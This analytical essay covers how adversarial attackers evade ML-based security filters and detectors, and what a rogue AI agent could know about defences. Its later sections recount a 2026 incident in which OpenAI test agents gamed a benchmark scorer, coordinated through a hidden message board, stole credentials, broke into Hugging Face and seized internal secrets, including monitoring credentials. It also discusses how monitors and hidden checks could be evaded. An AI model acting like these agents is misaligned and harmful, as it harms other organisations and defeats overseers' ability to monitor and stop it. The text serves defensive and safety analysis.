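A filter that stops 99% of attempts can therefore be very secure or almost useless, depending on what happens after an attempt fails. The same applies to MELON, the prompt-injection defence that let through 0.4% of submissions on one contest challenge. At that rate, an attacker with one identity would eventually succeed 4% of the time if d is 10% and 80% of the time if d is 0.1%.

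The formula omits the rate limit because the limit affects how long the attack takes, not how many failures the attacker survives. But if the company retrains its filter every week, an attacker slowed by the limit may have to start again before finding a way through.

With stateful detection, d also changes during the attack. The 2019 detector could not catch anyone during their first 50 queries, but then caught the unmodified attacks almost immediately. If p is 1%, those 50 undetected attempts give the attacker a 39% chance of success with each account. A detector that needs fewer queries for comparison would allow fewer undetected attempts, but might flag more honest customers.

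Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the table's figures. If p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, while d stays at 10%, the chance of success with one identity is about 37% instead of 9%. An attacker can also use what they learned with the next identity, so one attacker with ten identities would have a better chance than ten beginners with one identity each.

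Shared detection helps the company. If catching one identity exposes all ten, the attacker's chance of success falls from 62% to 9%, the same as with one identity. Even if each capture has only a 50% chance of exposing the rest, the chance of success falls to about 17% when the attacker uses the identities one after another.

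## What deployed security systems let an outsider see

An attacker can learn from a failed attempt only if they know that it failed. In almost all the experiments so far, the defence immediately returned at least a label for each query, but a company's system does not have to do that. For example, a jobs page could show every applicant the same thank-you message immediately, and the company could run the file filter overnight. Someone who uploaded altered malware would then see the same message whether the filter blocked the file, an analyst examined it a week later or a recruiter opened it. However, an honest applicant whose CV the filter blocked by mistake would not know to send it again.

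The filter's model is also one part of a longer chain. Other software may first unpack the file, identify its type and compare it with a list of known malware. Apruzzese and colleagues note that network traffic matching a known attack typically takes a separate path and never reaches a model. Fixed rules may override the model's score, and an analyst may make the final decision. Any answer the attacker gets is therefore the output of the whole chain.

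The parts of a system around the model can also help an attacker. Xiao and others, whose work Apruzzese and colleagues describe, attacked the step that processes a picture before it reaches the model. The processing turned the picture into a different one, which the model then labelled correctly.

### Open, closed and invisible systems

Apruzzese and colleagues sort machine-learning systems by what their users can see:

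- An open system has public source code. Any system is also open to its own developers.
- A closed system is proprietary. Users cannot inspect its code or its parts, but they can usually choose the input and see the output, sometimes for a fee or up to a query limit.
- An invisible system is one that only privileged users, such as administrators, control and configure. Everyone else affects it through ordinary activity, and may not know whether it reacted, when, why or what changed.

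The same system can belong to different categories for different people. The file filter is closed to a customer who buys it as a cloud service, but with the overnight checks it is invisible to an applicant. Google Cloud Vision, which Ilyas and colleagues attacked in 2018, is also closed to its customers. Someone attacking an invisible system often has less than decision-only access, because they may never see even the label.

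### Four layers at Facebook

The first of the paper's three case studies describes how Facebook stops spam, such as a pornographic picture with a link. One of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. Research on this problem usually imagines one classifier that looks at the picture and immediately allows or blocks it. Facebook has such classifiers, but they are the last of four layers:

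1. Automation: is a program, and not a person, taking this action?
2. Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer, for example by posting unusually fast?
4. Application: does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer caught them, so they do not know whether to change the picture, the account or the pace. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower rate limit without being blocked. A separate step then chooses the response, which could be a ban, a removal, a check that the user is human, or nothing for now, so the same post can get different responses at different times.

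Blocks from other layers would spoil many of the label-only attacks that work on a classifier alone. Suppose an attacker searches for the picture classifier's boundary by repeated halving, which takes about ten queries, and the classifier would allow five of them. If the other layers block 30% of this account's posts at random, all five get through only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The rest of the time, at least one unrelated block misdirects the search. The attacker could repeat each query to average out the noise, but the automation layer is designed to detect rapid repetition.

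Apruzzese and colleagues give no detection rates for any layer, so the case shows what an attacker faces but not how often attacks fail. Facebook also accepts that the third layer will miss the rare spammer who posts little and imitates an ordinary user, because a single spam post earns very little and most spammers have to post a lot. This tradeoff is sensible for spam but would be a poor one for the file filter, where an attacker may need to get only one file to one person.

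### A detector that reports to someone else

A network intrusion detector watches the traffic on a company's network for signs of an attack. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attacker can learn from one. The paper assumes the attacker already controls a computer inside the network and wants to stay hidden.

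When the detector finds something suspicious, it sends an alert to the administrators' console, which the attacker can't see. If the attacker copies files to an outside server and the transfer finishes, they can't tell whether the detector missed it, the alert is waiting in a queue, or an analyst has read the alert and started an investigation.

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, a June 2026 study by Prinos and Brush, cites work by Yang and others on real security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts, or between 2 and 13 a day, came from real attacks.

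Silence therefore tells the attacker very little. Suppose a detector flags 90% of transfers like this one, and analysts visibly respond to 20% of the flagged ones within a day. Before the transfer, the attacker has a 10% chance of going unnoticed. If nothing has happened after a day, the chance that the detector missed them is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 12%

After waiting a day, the attacker is two percentage points more confident that the detector did not flag the transfer. If the detector blocked every flagged transfer immediately, a completed transfer would prove that it had not been flagged.

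Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues think an attacker could get direct feedback from a detector in three ways. One is through automatic blocking, though the attacker has to know that the detector caused the block. Another is to get into the detector's logs or console, which few people can reach. The third is to buy the same product and test against it in private, as Outflank did with Microsoft Defender. For this the attacker has to find out which product the company uses, buy it and build a similar network, and may still not know the company's settings.

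Attackers on the live network also have to go slowly, because a burst of odd traffic can set off simpler alarms. This can stretch a search over days or weeks, which gives the company more time to find them by other means.

By contrast, Google Chrome's phishing detector ran on the attacker's own computer. It warned users about pages that imitate a real site to steal passwords. Researchers could make a page, open it in the browser and see whether the warning appeared, as often as they liked. According to Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, the researchers worked out the model's algorithm, parameters and most important features, and lowered one page's score from 0.99 to 0.45.

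Most research on network detectors has assumed that attackers have more access than a real network would give them. A 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues reviews 39 attack scenarios from research up to March 2021. In 18 of them, the attacker knew the trained model completely, and in seven others, the attacker could query it without limit. Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attacker more realistic if they can guess some of the features the detector uses, get no feedback from it and cannot see its training data.

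An attacker who gets no feedback from a detector can still evade it some of the time. In an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, the attacker knew only some of the features and could not query the detector, but lowered its detection rate from 99.9% to 70% by changing the contents of malicious traffic. Without feedback, the attacker cannot tell which 30% got through. In an experiment by Wu and others, an attacker who did get feedback evaded a detector in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries. The detectors and traffic differed, so the gap between 30% and 80% is only a rough guide to how much feedback helps.

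### Altered traffic still has to work

An attacker on a network has to change real traffic (a problem-space attack), while most of the studies changed the measurements that the detector takes from it (a feature-space attack). Only five of the 39 scenarios changed the traffic.

Suppose malware sends 2 megabytes in 10 seconds, and the detector measures the duration, the amount of data and the speed, which is 200 kilobytes per second. A program that edits the measurements might change only the speed, to 100 kilobytes per second, to evade detection, but no real traffic can have those three values together. To halve the speed, the attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses. The transfer then takes 20 seconds, which might itself look suspicious.

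Some values are impossible for other reasons, such as a packet size above 64 kilobytes. Altered traffic also has to keep working, so a hacked computer must still be able to read the instructions sent to it. Similarly, changing a program's bytes at random usually breaks it. Attackers therefore tend to add material and leave the working part alone. Wu's attack added redundant data to packets, and the winners of the 2020 malware contest put their malware inside another program.

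The attacker also controls only part of what the detector measures. The computer at the other end determines the replies, and a busy network adds delays. Someone altering live traffic must make each change before knowing which packets will follow. Apruzzese and colleagues praise an attack by Nasr and others that works within this limit, so the limit makes evasion harder but not impossible.

To edit the measurements directly, an attacker would have to take over the part of the detector that produces them, and with that access they could probably switch the detector off instead.

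### Phishing pages and a phishing contest

In the second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The team then went through the records of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to compare screenshots of web pages with the brands that phishers imitate.

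In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 most imitated sites, it classified 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might have been altered to fool the detector. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

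The 100 pages used simple tricks, often more than one per page, and showed no sign that anyone had calculated a gradient. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20, left out the name on 16 and left out the logo on 13. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

The way the pages were chosen weakens this evidence. A very successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also picked the pages by eye, and gradient attacks on images often make changes that people cannot see. The sample may also include pages that did not fool the detector, since it was only uncertain about them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove how a page was made without asking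 the person who made it.

A phisher gets very poor feedback from this detector. They would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own page and wait to see whether it appeared on a block list.

The third case study, the 2021 phishing contest, gave attackers far more information, because every query returned a probability. A page beat a detector if that probability was below 0.1. The winners made 320 queries, or about 5 for each combination of page and detector, while the fourth team made 9,982, or about 143 for each. So skilled attackers who can see scores may need very few attempts.

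The rules probably lowered the query counts, because they ranked teams with equal scores by how few queries they used. The winners said they first considered training a copy of the detectors but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leaders had used. Training a copy takes many queries but perhaps less human work. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of the winners' account because the dates do not quite fit. But a criminal who can query freely and has to pay for expert time might well prefer the automated approach that the fourth team seems to have taken.

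### A defence that its owner cannot fully see

Insiders can also find these systems hard to read. Prinos and Brush studied Microsoft Defender XDR, which watches a company's computers for attacks and can respond automatically. They built a test network of eight computers and let two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, choose which of Defender's rules to switch on. They then used NodeZero, an automated security-testing product, to attack the network 20 times over nine days.

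The rules the models chose produced 1.8% of the blocks in Claude's trials and 0.7% in the Cisco model's. Defender's automatic response system produced the rest. Customers can set how much autonomy this system has, but cannot see how it decides.

Defender's behaviour also changed without anyone changing its settings. Between two tests run two days apart, both without added rules, automatic blocks rose from 111 to 991. Earlier tests may explain part of the rise, since old alerts make Defender treat a computer as riskier. In some early trials, Defender isolated machines and restricted user accounts so quickly that NodeZero achieved almost nothing for several runs in a row. After the first two pairs of trials, the researchers cleared the alert history between runs.

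An attacker could easily misread such a system. Nearly all the restrictions fell on the first user account NodeZero had taken over, while its other accounts were unaffected. Someone whose attack failed might abandon a good method when the problem was the account. Private testing might not reveal this. Outflank, for example, tested each program on a new virtual machine, which had no history of alerts.

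Endpoint protection reveals more to an attacker than a network detector that only sends alerts, because an attacker on the machine can see that a program did not run. NodeZero recorded 15 cases in which a program had arrived but something stopped it. Defender's event log had a matching block for 13. In the other two, the attacker had better information than the owner, though two cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The log was also slow and incomplete for some rules. It reported each process at most once an hour, and the typical gap between an attack and the nearest report from the relevant rule was 8 to 24 minutes.

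These results come from one small laboratory network, one security product and one attacking tool owned by the researchers' employer, Horizon3.ai. The share of blocks from each source varied a lot between trials. The study is better evidence that deployed defences can change from day to day than of how much they typically change.

### What 271 practitioners reported

The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues shows how common each kind of access is, which these cases do not. However, it covers AI systems in general, and only 13.7% of the respondents' companies were in cybersecurity.

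About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, 7.4% accepted inputs but showed no outputs, and 25.1% gave outsiders no access. A quarter of respondents did not answer all the questions. Outsiders had what they need for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%.

The 4.1% probably understates how many attackers could calculate useful gradients. In the survey, 48.1% of respondents took a model from someone else and trained it further. An outsider who can identify and download the original model has a very good surrogate. The survey does not report how many of these original models were public.

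The table compares how many queries respondents allowed with how many published attacks needed. For evasion, Grosse and colleagues used the smallest number reported for each attack.

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Evasion papers that needed this many | Model-stealing papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
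| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | about 15.5% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues correctly conclude that research concentrates on the query range least common in practice, but this makes the mismatch look larger than it is, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system that allows more. The rows add up to about 24% of respondents who allowed at least 1,000 queries, over half of those who allowed any. About 17% allowed at least 100,000. The assumed access is too high for most systems but about right for a large minority.

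The survey provides little information about the quality of the feedback or the consequences of being noticed. The researchers had planned to ask whether systems hide their confidence scores, but people who tested the questionnaire found this too specific. The researchers did ask how easily respondents would notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale, which made them useless. So the survey can't distinguish systems that reveal scores from those that reveal only decisions, or show how many of the systems without a query limit would ban a suspicious user.

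Respondents who knew more about security did not give outsiders less access, and company size made no clear difference. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may matter more. If so, a company might open a closed system to the public for commercial reasons without considering what this gives an attacker.

### If real attackers do not compute gradients

Practitioners often dismiss white-box results as irrelevant in practice. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of practitioners, and the slides for a talk on the survey list three reasons they gave for calling evasion irrelevant: they controlled access to the data, the attack made no sense for their use of AI, or they doubted that there was an attacker.

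Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, made a stronger version of the argument in a 2022 online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He thought that finding an evasive change to a file was easy compared with building a tool that produced varied attacks with no common trace. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. He also asked why a company should prioritize these attacks when many simpler ones already got through.

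Berlin's last point is a good reason to fix the simpler attacks first, but it also means that the defences are weak. If a phisher can confuse a detector by cropping a logo, the detector would probably fail a white-box test too, and the company can learn that it is weak without using gradients. The white-box test becomes more useful once the detector can handle cropped logos and the company wants to know what else might fool it.

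Attackers also consider how much effort a method takes. Suppose blurring a logo takes an hour and works, while a gradient attack takes a month and works better. Sensible phishers will blur logos, so gradient attacks won't appear in records of their attacks, even if the detector is vulnerable to them. The records show which working method took the least effort against the defences of that time, but not what would happen if the company blocked it.

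Most of this evidence also describes people working in 2023 or earlier, when only people could do the expert work that the phishing contest required. AI agents can now do some expert work of this kind, such as improving gradient attacks, as in *Claudini*, or testing malware, as in the operation that Sophos found. A more capable attacker might therefore use methods that were not worth the effort in 2022. But agents also make simple attacks easier, so it is hard to predict whether gradient attacks will become more common.

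Skill does not provide access, however. A gradient attack still needs the model's parameters or a good surrogate. Even a very capable attacker who uploads a file to the jobs page sees the same thank-you message as anyone else, though they may be able to guess more from it or find another way in.

Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to study white-box attackers, who have perfect knowledge, and object only when reviewers reject a defence because it assumes a weaker attacker. One of their reviewers asked them to separate defences that withstand anyone limited to queries from defences that work only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. The overnight checks could belong to the first group, since an applicant who knows about them still does not get an answer. Keeping the filter's brand secret belongs to the second group, and a former employee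 or a job advertisement could reveal it.

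## What a rogue AI agent could know and how often it could try

A rogue AI agent might resemble the researcher with a full copy of the model or the stranger at the jobs page, and which one it resembles matters for an older dispute about how to prepare for dangerous AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. He instead described a large collection of AI services, each built for particular jobs. Some of these services might be agents, but he thought AI could advance without relying on them.

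According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Drexler accepts that someone will eventually build a self-improving, general-purpose agent and that the results could be very bad. But he hopes that people will already have powerful AI services by then, including anomaly detectors that could notice the agent causing trouble and strategic planners that could help people decide how to stop it. Drexler has also argued that powerful actors would hesitate to attempt a takeover, because others might well stop them and leave them worse off.

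Research on adaptive attacks suggests an objection:

1. The detectors are trained models, so some harmful activity will look harmless to them.
2. An attacker with full knowledge of a model and enough attempts can usually find such activity.
3. A rogue agent would have nearly full knowledge.
4. It would also have enough attempts.

The published attacks support the second step well for the defences they tested. The third and fourth steps are claims about what the agent knows and how often it can try, and either can be true without the other. For example, an agent might know the design of every detector but get only one attempt.

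The objection also assumes the detectors stay the same while the agent tries to evade them. Drexler's defenders could use AI to repair detectors as well as run them. Repair helps only if the defenders notice that a detector has failed and can change it faster than the agent adapts.

### Public designs and hidden settings

An agent can read every paper, manual and open-source program behind a company's detector, probably much faster than a person. The MELON experiment showed that this knowledge is valuable. But a published design doesn't show how a particular company has set up its detector.

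Suppose the file-filter company uses a published design but blocks files that score 0.3 or more instead of the usual 0.5. An agent that tests its malware on its own copy of the filter and stops at a score of 0.45 will fail. It could keep changing the file until it scores 0.1, so hiding the threshold makes the attack take more work but doesn't prevent it.

A hidden extra check is harder for the agent to plan for, because it does not know what the check examines and so cannot rehearse against it. If the company has two unannounced checks, and each independently catches half of such files, a file that is certain to pass the filter has only a 25% chance of getting past both.

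Nobody can work out a good random password by reading about the system that uses it, but people sometimes publish passwords by mistake or leave a secret value at the software's default. Agents exploited both mistakes in July 2026.

### Software an agent can take apart

Reverse-engineering a commercial program used to require scarce experts, as it did with Cylance's antivirus product. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code for closed-source programs, and that it had used the model to find vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. This is a developer's account of its own model, but if it is broadly right, vendors can no longer expect keeping source code closed to protect a shipped product for long.

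However, an agent can analyse only what the vendor ships. Part of the scoring may happen on the vendor's servers, as with Apple's planned second check for NeuralHash. The agent also can't learn from the shipped program which rules a particular customer has added or which alerts the customer's staff will read.

### An agent inside the organisation

A company that deploys an AI agent usually gives it documents, passwords and tools. The recruiters' assistant at the file-filter company could probably read the staff handbook and see which CVs reached the recruiters. It wouldn't need access to the console where the security team reads alerts, so it might be unable to see much of the company's security. Nobody may have written down what the team would do about an alert on a Sunday night, in which case the agent couldn't look that up either.

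UK AISI tests what agents can do inside a network using ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the agent to find. In spring 2026, it reported that a model had for the first time completed a long attack on a simulated company network. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The result is good evidence that an agent can find its way around an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't show how long the agent would last if someone were trying to remove it.

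### Stolen weights and shared weights

An agent could also obtain the weights (parameters) of the defender's model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of weight theft by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack them. It also describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states. The number of possible routes makes theft plausible but does not establish how likely it is at any particular company.

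An agent with stolen weights could calculate gradients and test attacks in private. It might also be good at gradient attacks, since the AI agent in *Claudini* improved on published ones. But the weights might not include the company's written instructions to the model, the threshold it uses or the other checks around it.

The attacker and the defender may also use the same model without any theft, since a company might build its monitor on the model that runs its agents. This gives an agent less than white-box access, because an agent on a company's servers normally cannot read its own weights. It may still be good at predicting the monitor's judgments, since the monitor is another copy of the same model with different instructions.

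### Three agents compared

The table applies the four dimensions used earlier to three possible agents. Real cases could differ from all of them.

| Agent | Knowledge of the defence | Feedback | Number of attempts | If noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on rented computers | Published designs, leaked passwords and anything it can buy | Full answers from products it has bought, often very little from the live target | As many as its money and accounts allow | Loses an account or a server and can start again |
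| Agent deployed inside the target | Internal documents, passwords and tools, but probably not the alert rules | Sees whether an action worked, but perhaps not whether it caused an alert | Many, all on systems that the company can record | The company can stop every copy it runs |
| Agent holding the defender's weights | The complete model, but perhaps not its instructions, its threshold or the checks around it | Scores and gradients from the copy, only the usual answer from the live system | Unlimited on the copy, perhaps few on the live system | The defender can replace the model, though the old copy may remain a good surrogate |

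Only the agent with the weights has white-box access, and that access covers just one part of the defence. The agent inside the company has the most useful knowledge of everything else, but the company can switch it off. The agent outside the company knows the least and is the hardest to get rid of.

An agent can also go from insider to outsider, or the reverse. An insider might steal its own weights and move them to rented computers, where the company that deployed it could no longer stop it. An outsider that finds a working password gains some of an insider's access.

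Getting caught can also be less of a setback for an agent with many copies than for an employee, who would lose their job and may therefore be deterred from trying at all. If a company stops one of a thousand copies, the others can continue with whatever that copy learned, unless the company realises that it has to stop all of them.

### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were insiders at OpenAI and started as outsiders at Hugging Face, so the case provides evidence about both positions.

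OpenAI published a technical report on the breach and also invited outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a research group. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Most were far too long for a person to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them and expect that some errors remain.

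The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The models all ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because the company wanted to measure what they could do. In later tests, OpenAI found that its usual product set-up could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The breach is therefore a poor guide to how often OpenAI's customers would see such behaviour, but a better guide to what agents can do once they start an attack.

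These agents were a mild version of the rogue agent that worries Drexler, because they were trying to pass a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping what it could do. Still, the agents attacked other companies' systems in order to cheat, a goal OpenAI had not authorised.

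### What the agents knew and what they got wrong

Each agent started with a task, ordinary software tools and access to Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task had a strong reason to look for another way to pass.

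The agents knew a lot about the test because its creators had published a paper on it. Within an hour of the first message on the agents' main message board, one agent suggested that they could calculate the flag for any task. The method was public, and the agent guessed that OpenAI had left a secret starting value at its default. Another agent later extracted a real flag, and it matched the calculated one. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the agents had both the design and the key, because the key was still set to its published value.

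The agents also concluded from the same paper that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags.

The agents had no safe way to find this out. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not learn from the result and try again. The scorer was close to an invisible system for them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, even though they worked inside the company that ran the scorer and had access to the published design.

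This mistake also seems to have led the agents to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for other runs of the test, which might contain clues about how the scorer worked. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it believes the agents were instead trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online.

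The investigators' explanation is probably closer to the truth, because they could read the agents' reasoning and many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. If so, the agents broke into another company partly to get the design knowledge that the white-box premise assumes they would already have. The agents were probably looking in the wrong place, because OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure. One of the main coordinating agents also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs the agents had to break into, but the agents it sent to check found no connection.

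The agents were very good at using public information and bad at telling when it did not apply. The scorer was not a security product, but an agent could misjudge a company's detector in the same way if the company had switched off a documented check or added an undocumented one. The investigators studied events only up to 13 July. By 19 July, agents had much deeper access to OpenAI's own systems and might have discovered their mistake if OpenAI had not stopped them.

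### How the agents shared what they learned

The agents communicated by leaving messages on the package server. The main message board started late on 8 July, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In more than half of the messages, agents shared information or ideas.

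Sharing let agents use discoveries they could not have made themselves or had not had time to make. On 10 July, one agent found access credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset, 14 by OpenAI's count, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent tricked one of Hugging Face's servers into revealing internal credentials, which were on the board 26 minutes later. Other agents reproduced the method, and hundreds abandoned their own projects to join in.

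Hugging Face's setup then gave the agents more access than one stolen credential should provide. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), one shared credential carried full administrator rights. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running their first program on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access in several groups of machines.

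None of this required knowledge of how Hugging Face detected intruders. The agents succeeded with leaked credentials, weaknesses in how the company processed datasets, and whatever they found after getting in. The breach is strong evidence that outsiders can quickly gain insider access, but it does not show that these agents had white-box knowledge of any detector.

The message board also kept what agents had found after those agents stopped running. When one agent took over a task from another, it received the earlier agent's notes as files. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access.

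Some knowledge seems to have survived after OpenAI deleted the agents' messages. The company wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the server on 6 July, but agents set up a new one two days later. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that agents had learned to improvise ways of communicating and that training had reinforced this. The company thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea to them. If so, agents may still be likely to do the same thing again after a defender removes every file they left.

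### How often the agents tried

Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier, reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. That is about 160 an hour, or 3,900 a day. If a service had counted every action as a query and allowed each account 1,000 a day, the agents could have kept up this pace with four accounts, and they had credentials for at least 14. The comparison is rough because many of the actions were not queries to a public service.

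A repair at OpenAI shows more clearly what repeated attempts can do. In late June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the vulnerable routes and stopped giving new agents the shared credential that the earlier ones had misused. The new server came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach the internet through it failed later that day.

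Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The repaired server had withstood the new tests for at most about a day. The agents found other weaknesses in the same product, so they did not need to undo the repair.

This was an adaptive attack on a defence that changed, and the attackers adapted faster. However, the defence consisted of access rules on a commercial server whose makers did not know about the flaws, so the attack does not show that agents could defeat a retrained detector as quickly. OpenAI does not say how many approaches failed, or whether the agents found the flaws by studying Artifactory's code or by probing the running server.

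Having many copies also made an individual agent's failure matter less. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. Coordinating agents looked for volunteers among those that had nearly used up their budgets, and sometimes pressured them. A human gang could do something similar, but its members would have much more to lose.

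The investigators think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with a long time to work. Nobody has tested this by giving one agent the same tasks and the same total budget. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 joined the main message board, but neither report counts the failed attempts, so the chance that one attempt succeeded cannot be calculated. The breach therefore cannot be used to estimate the two probabilities in the earlier model of success before detection.

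### When people noticed

OpenAI noticed parts of what the agents were doing several times before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents were doing | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Sharing messages and reaching the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | Scanning the internal network, a day after becoming administrators of the package server | OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but advised that the test could continue |
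| 4–5 July | Overloading the package server | OpenAI took the server offline and found that agents had taken it over |
| 8–10 July | Building a new message board and collecting leaked credentials | OpenAI did not stop the tests |
| 11–13 July | Breaking into Hugging Face and spreading through its systems | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI responded to an alert, stopped the tests and connected its agents to the breach |

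According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI overlooked some warning signs and did not act on others. OpenAI says incident responders did not realise in early July how important the messages between agents were.

In the earlier model, the attack ends when the defender catches the attacker. Here, OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents on 27 June, but its staff let them carry on, so the model should count only detections that lead someone to stop the attack. Even an agent that knew every alert rule could not have predicted the staff's decision, which in this case helped the agents.

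At Hugging Face, the agents had about 58 hours between the first confirmed leak of internal data and the last action the company reconstructed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack spread over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they did not always do so before.

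When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some agents mistook the defender's response for a technical fault, even though they had been inside the company's systems for two days. One supposed that a credential had expired. Another guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

Revoking credentials worked, but by then the attack was much weaker than when it had started two days earlier. A large share of the agents on the message board had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators' AI had identified as the most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why they stopped, although the investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs. If those agents had kept running, they might have found other ways in before Hugging Face acted, as the agents at OpenAI did after the server repair.

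On 19 July, an alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI staff began stopping the tests more than five hours later, at 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. By the time staff stepped in, the agents were gaining the sort of inside knowledge of the defences that the white-box premise describes, but the monitoring had already detected them.

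On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. This did not deter the agents, though Drexler thinks such an outcome would deter powerful actors. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI was also able to stop the model only because all the copies ran on its own computers.

### AI on the defenders' side

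Hugging Face's defence was a small example of what Drexler proposed. The company used language models to sort through its security alerts, and connecting those alerts revealed the attack. It then used AI agents to analyse the record of the intrusion, and says the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first sought that help from leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. Drexler's services can protect people only if defenders can use them during an attack, and safeguards against misuse may make that harder.

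Most of the attack also came from a model that only a few people at OpenAI could use. OpenAI says the model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its advantage may not have been large. Still, Hugging Face could not have tested its defences against that model beforehand. Drexler hopes that strong defensive services will arrive before strong rogue agents, but in this case Hugging Face was attacked by the model before having any access to it.

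OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers with its coding product flagged most of the dangerous actions.

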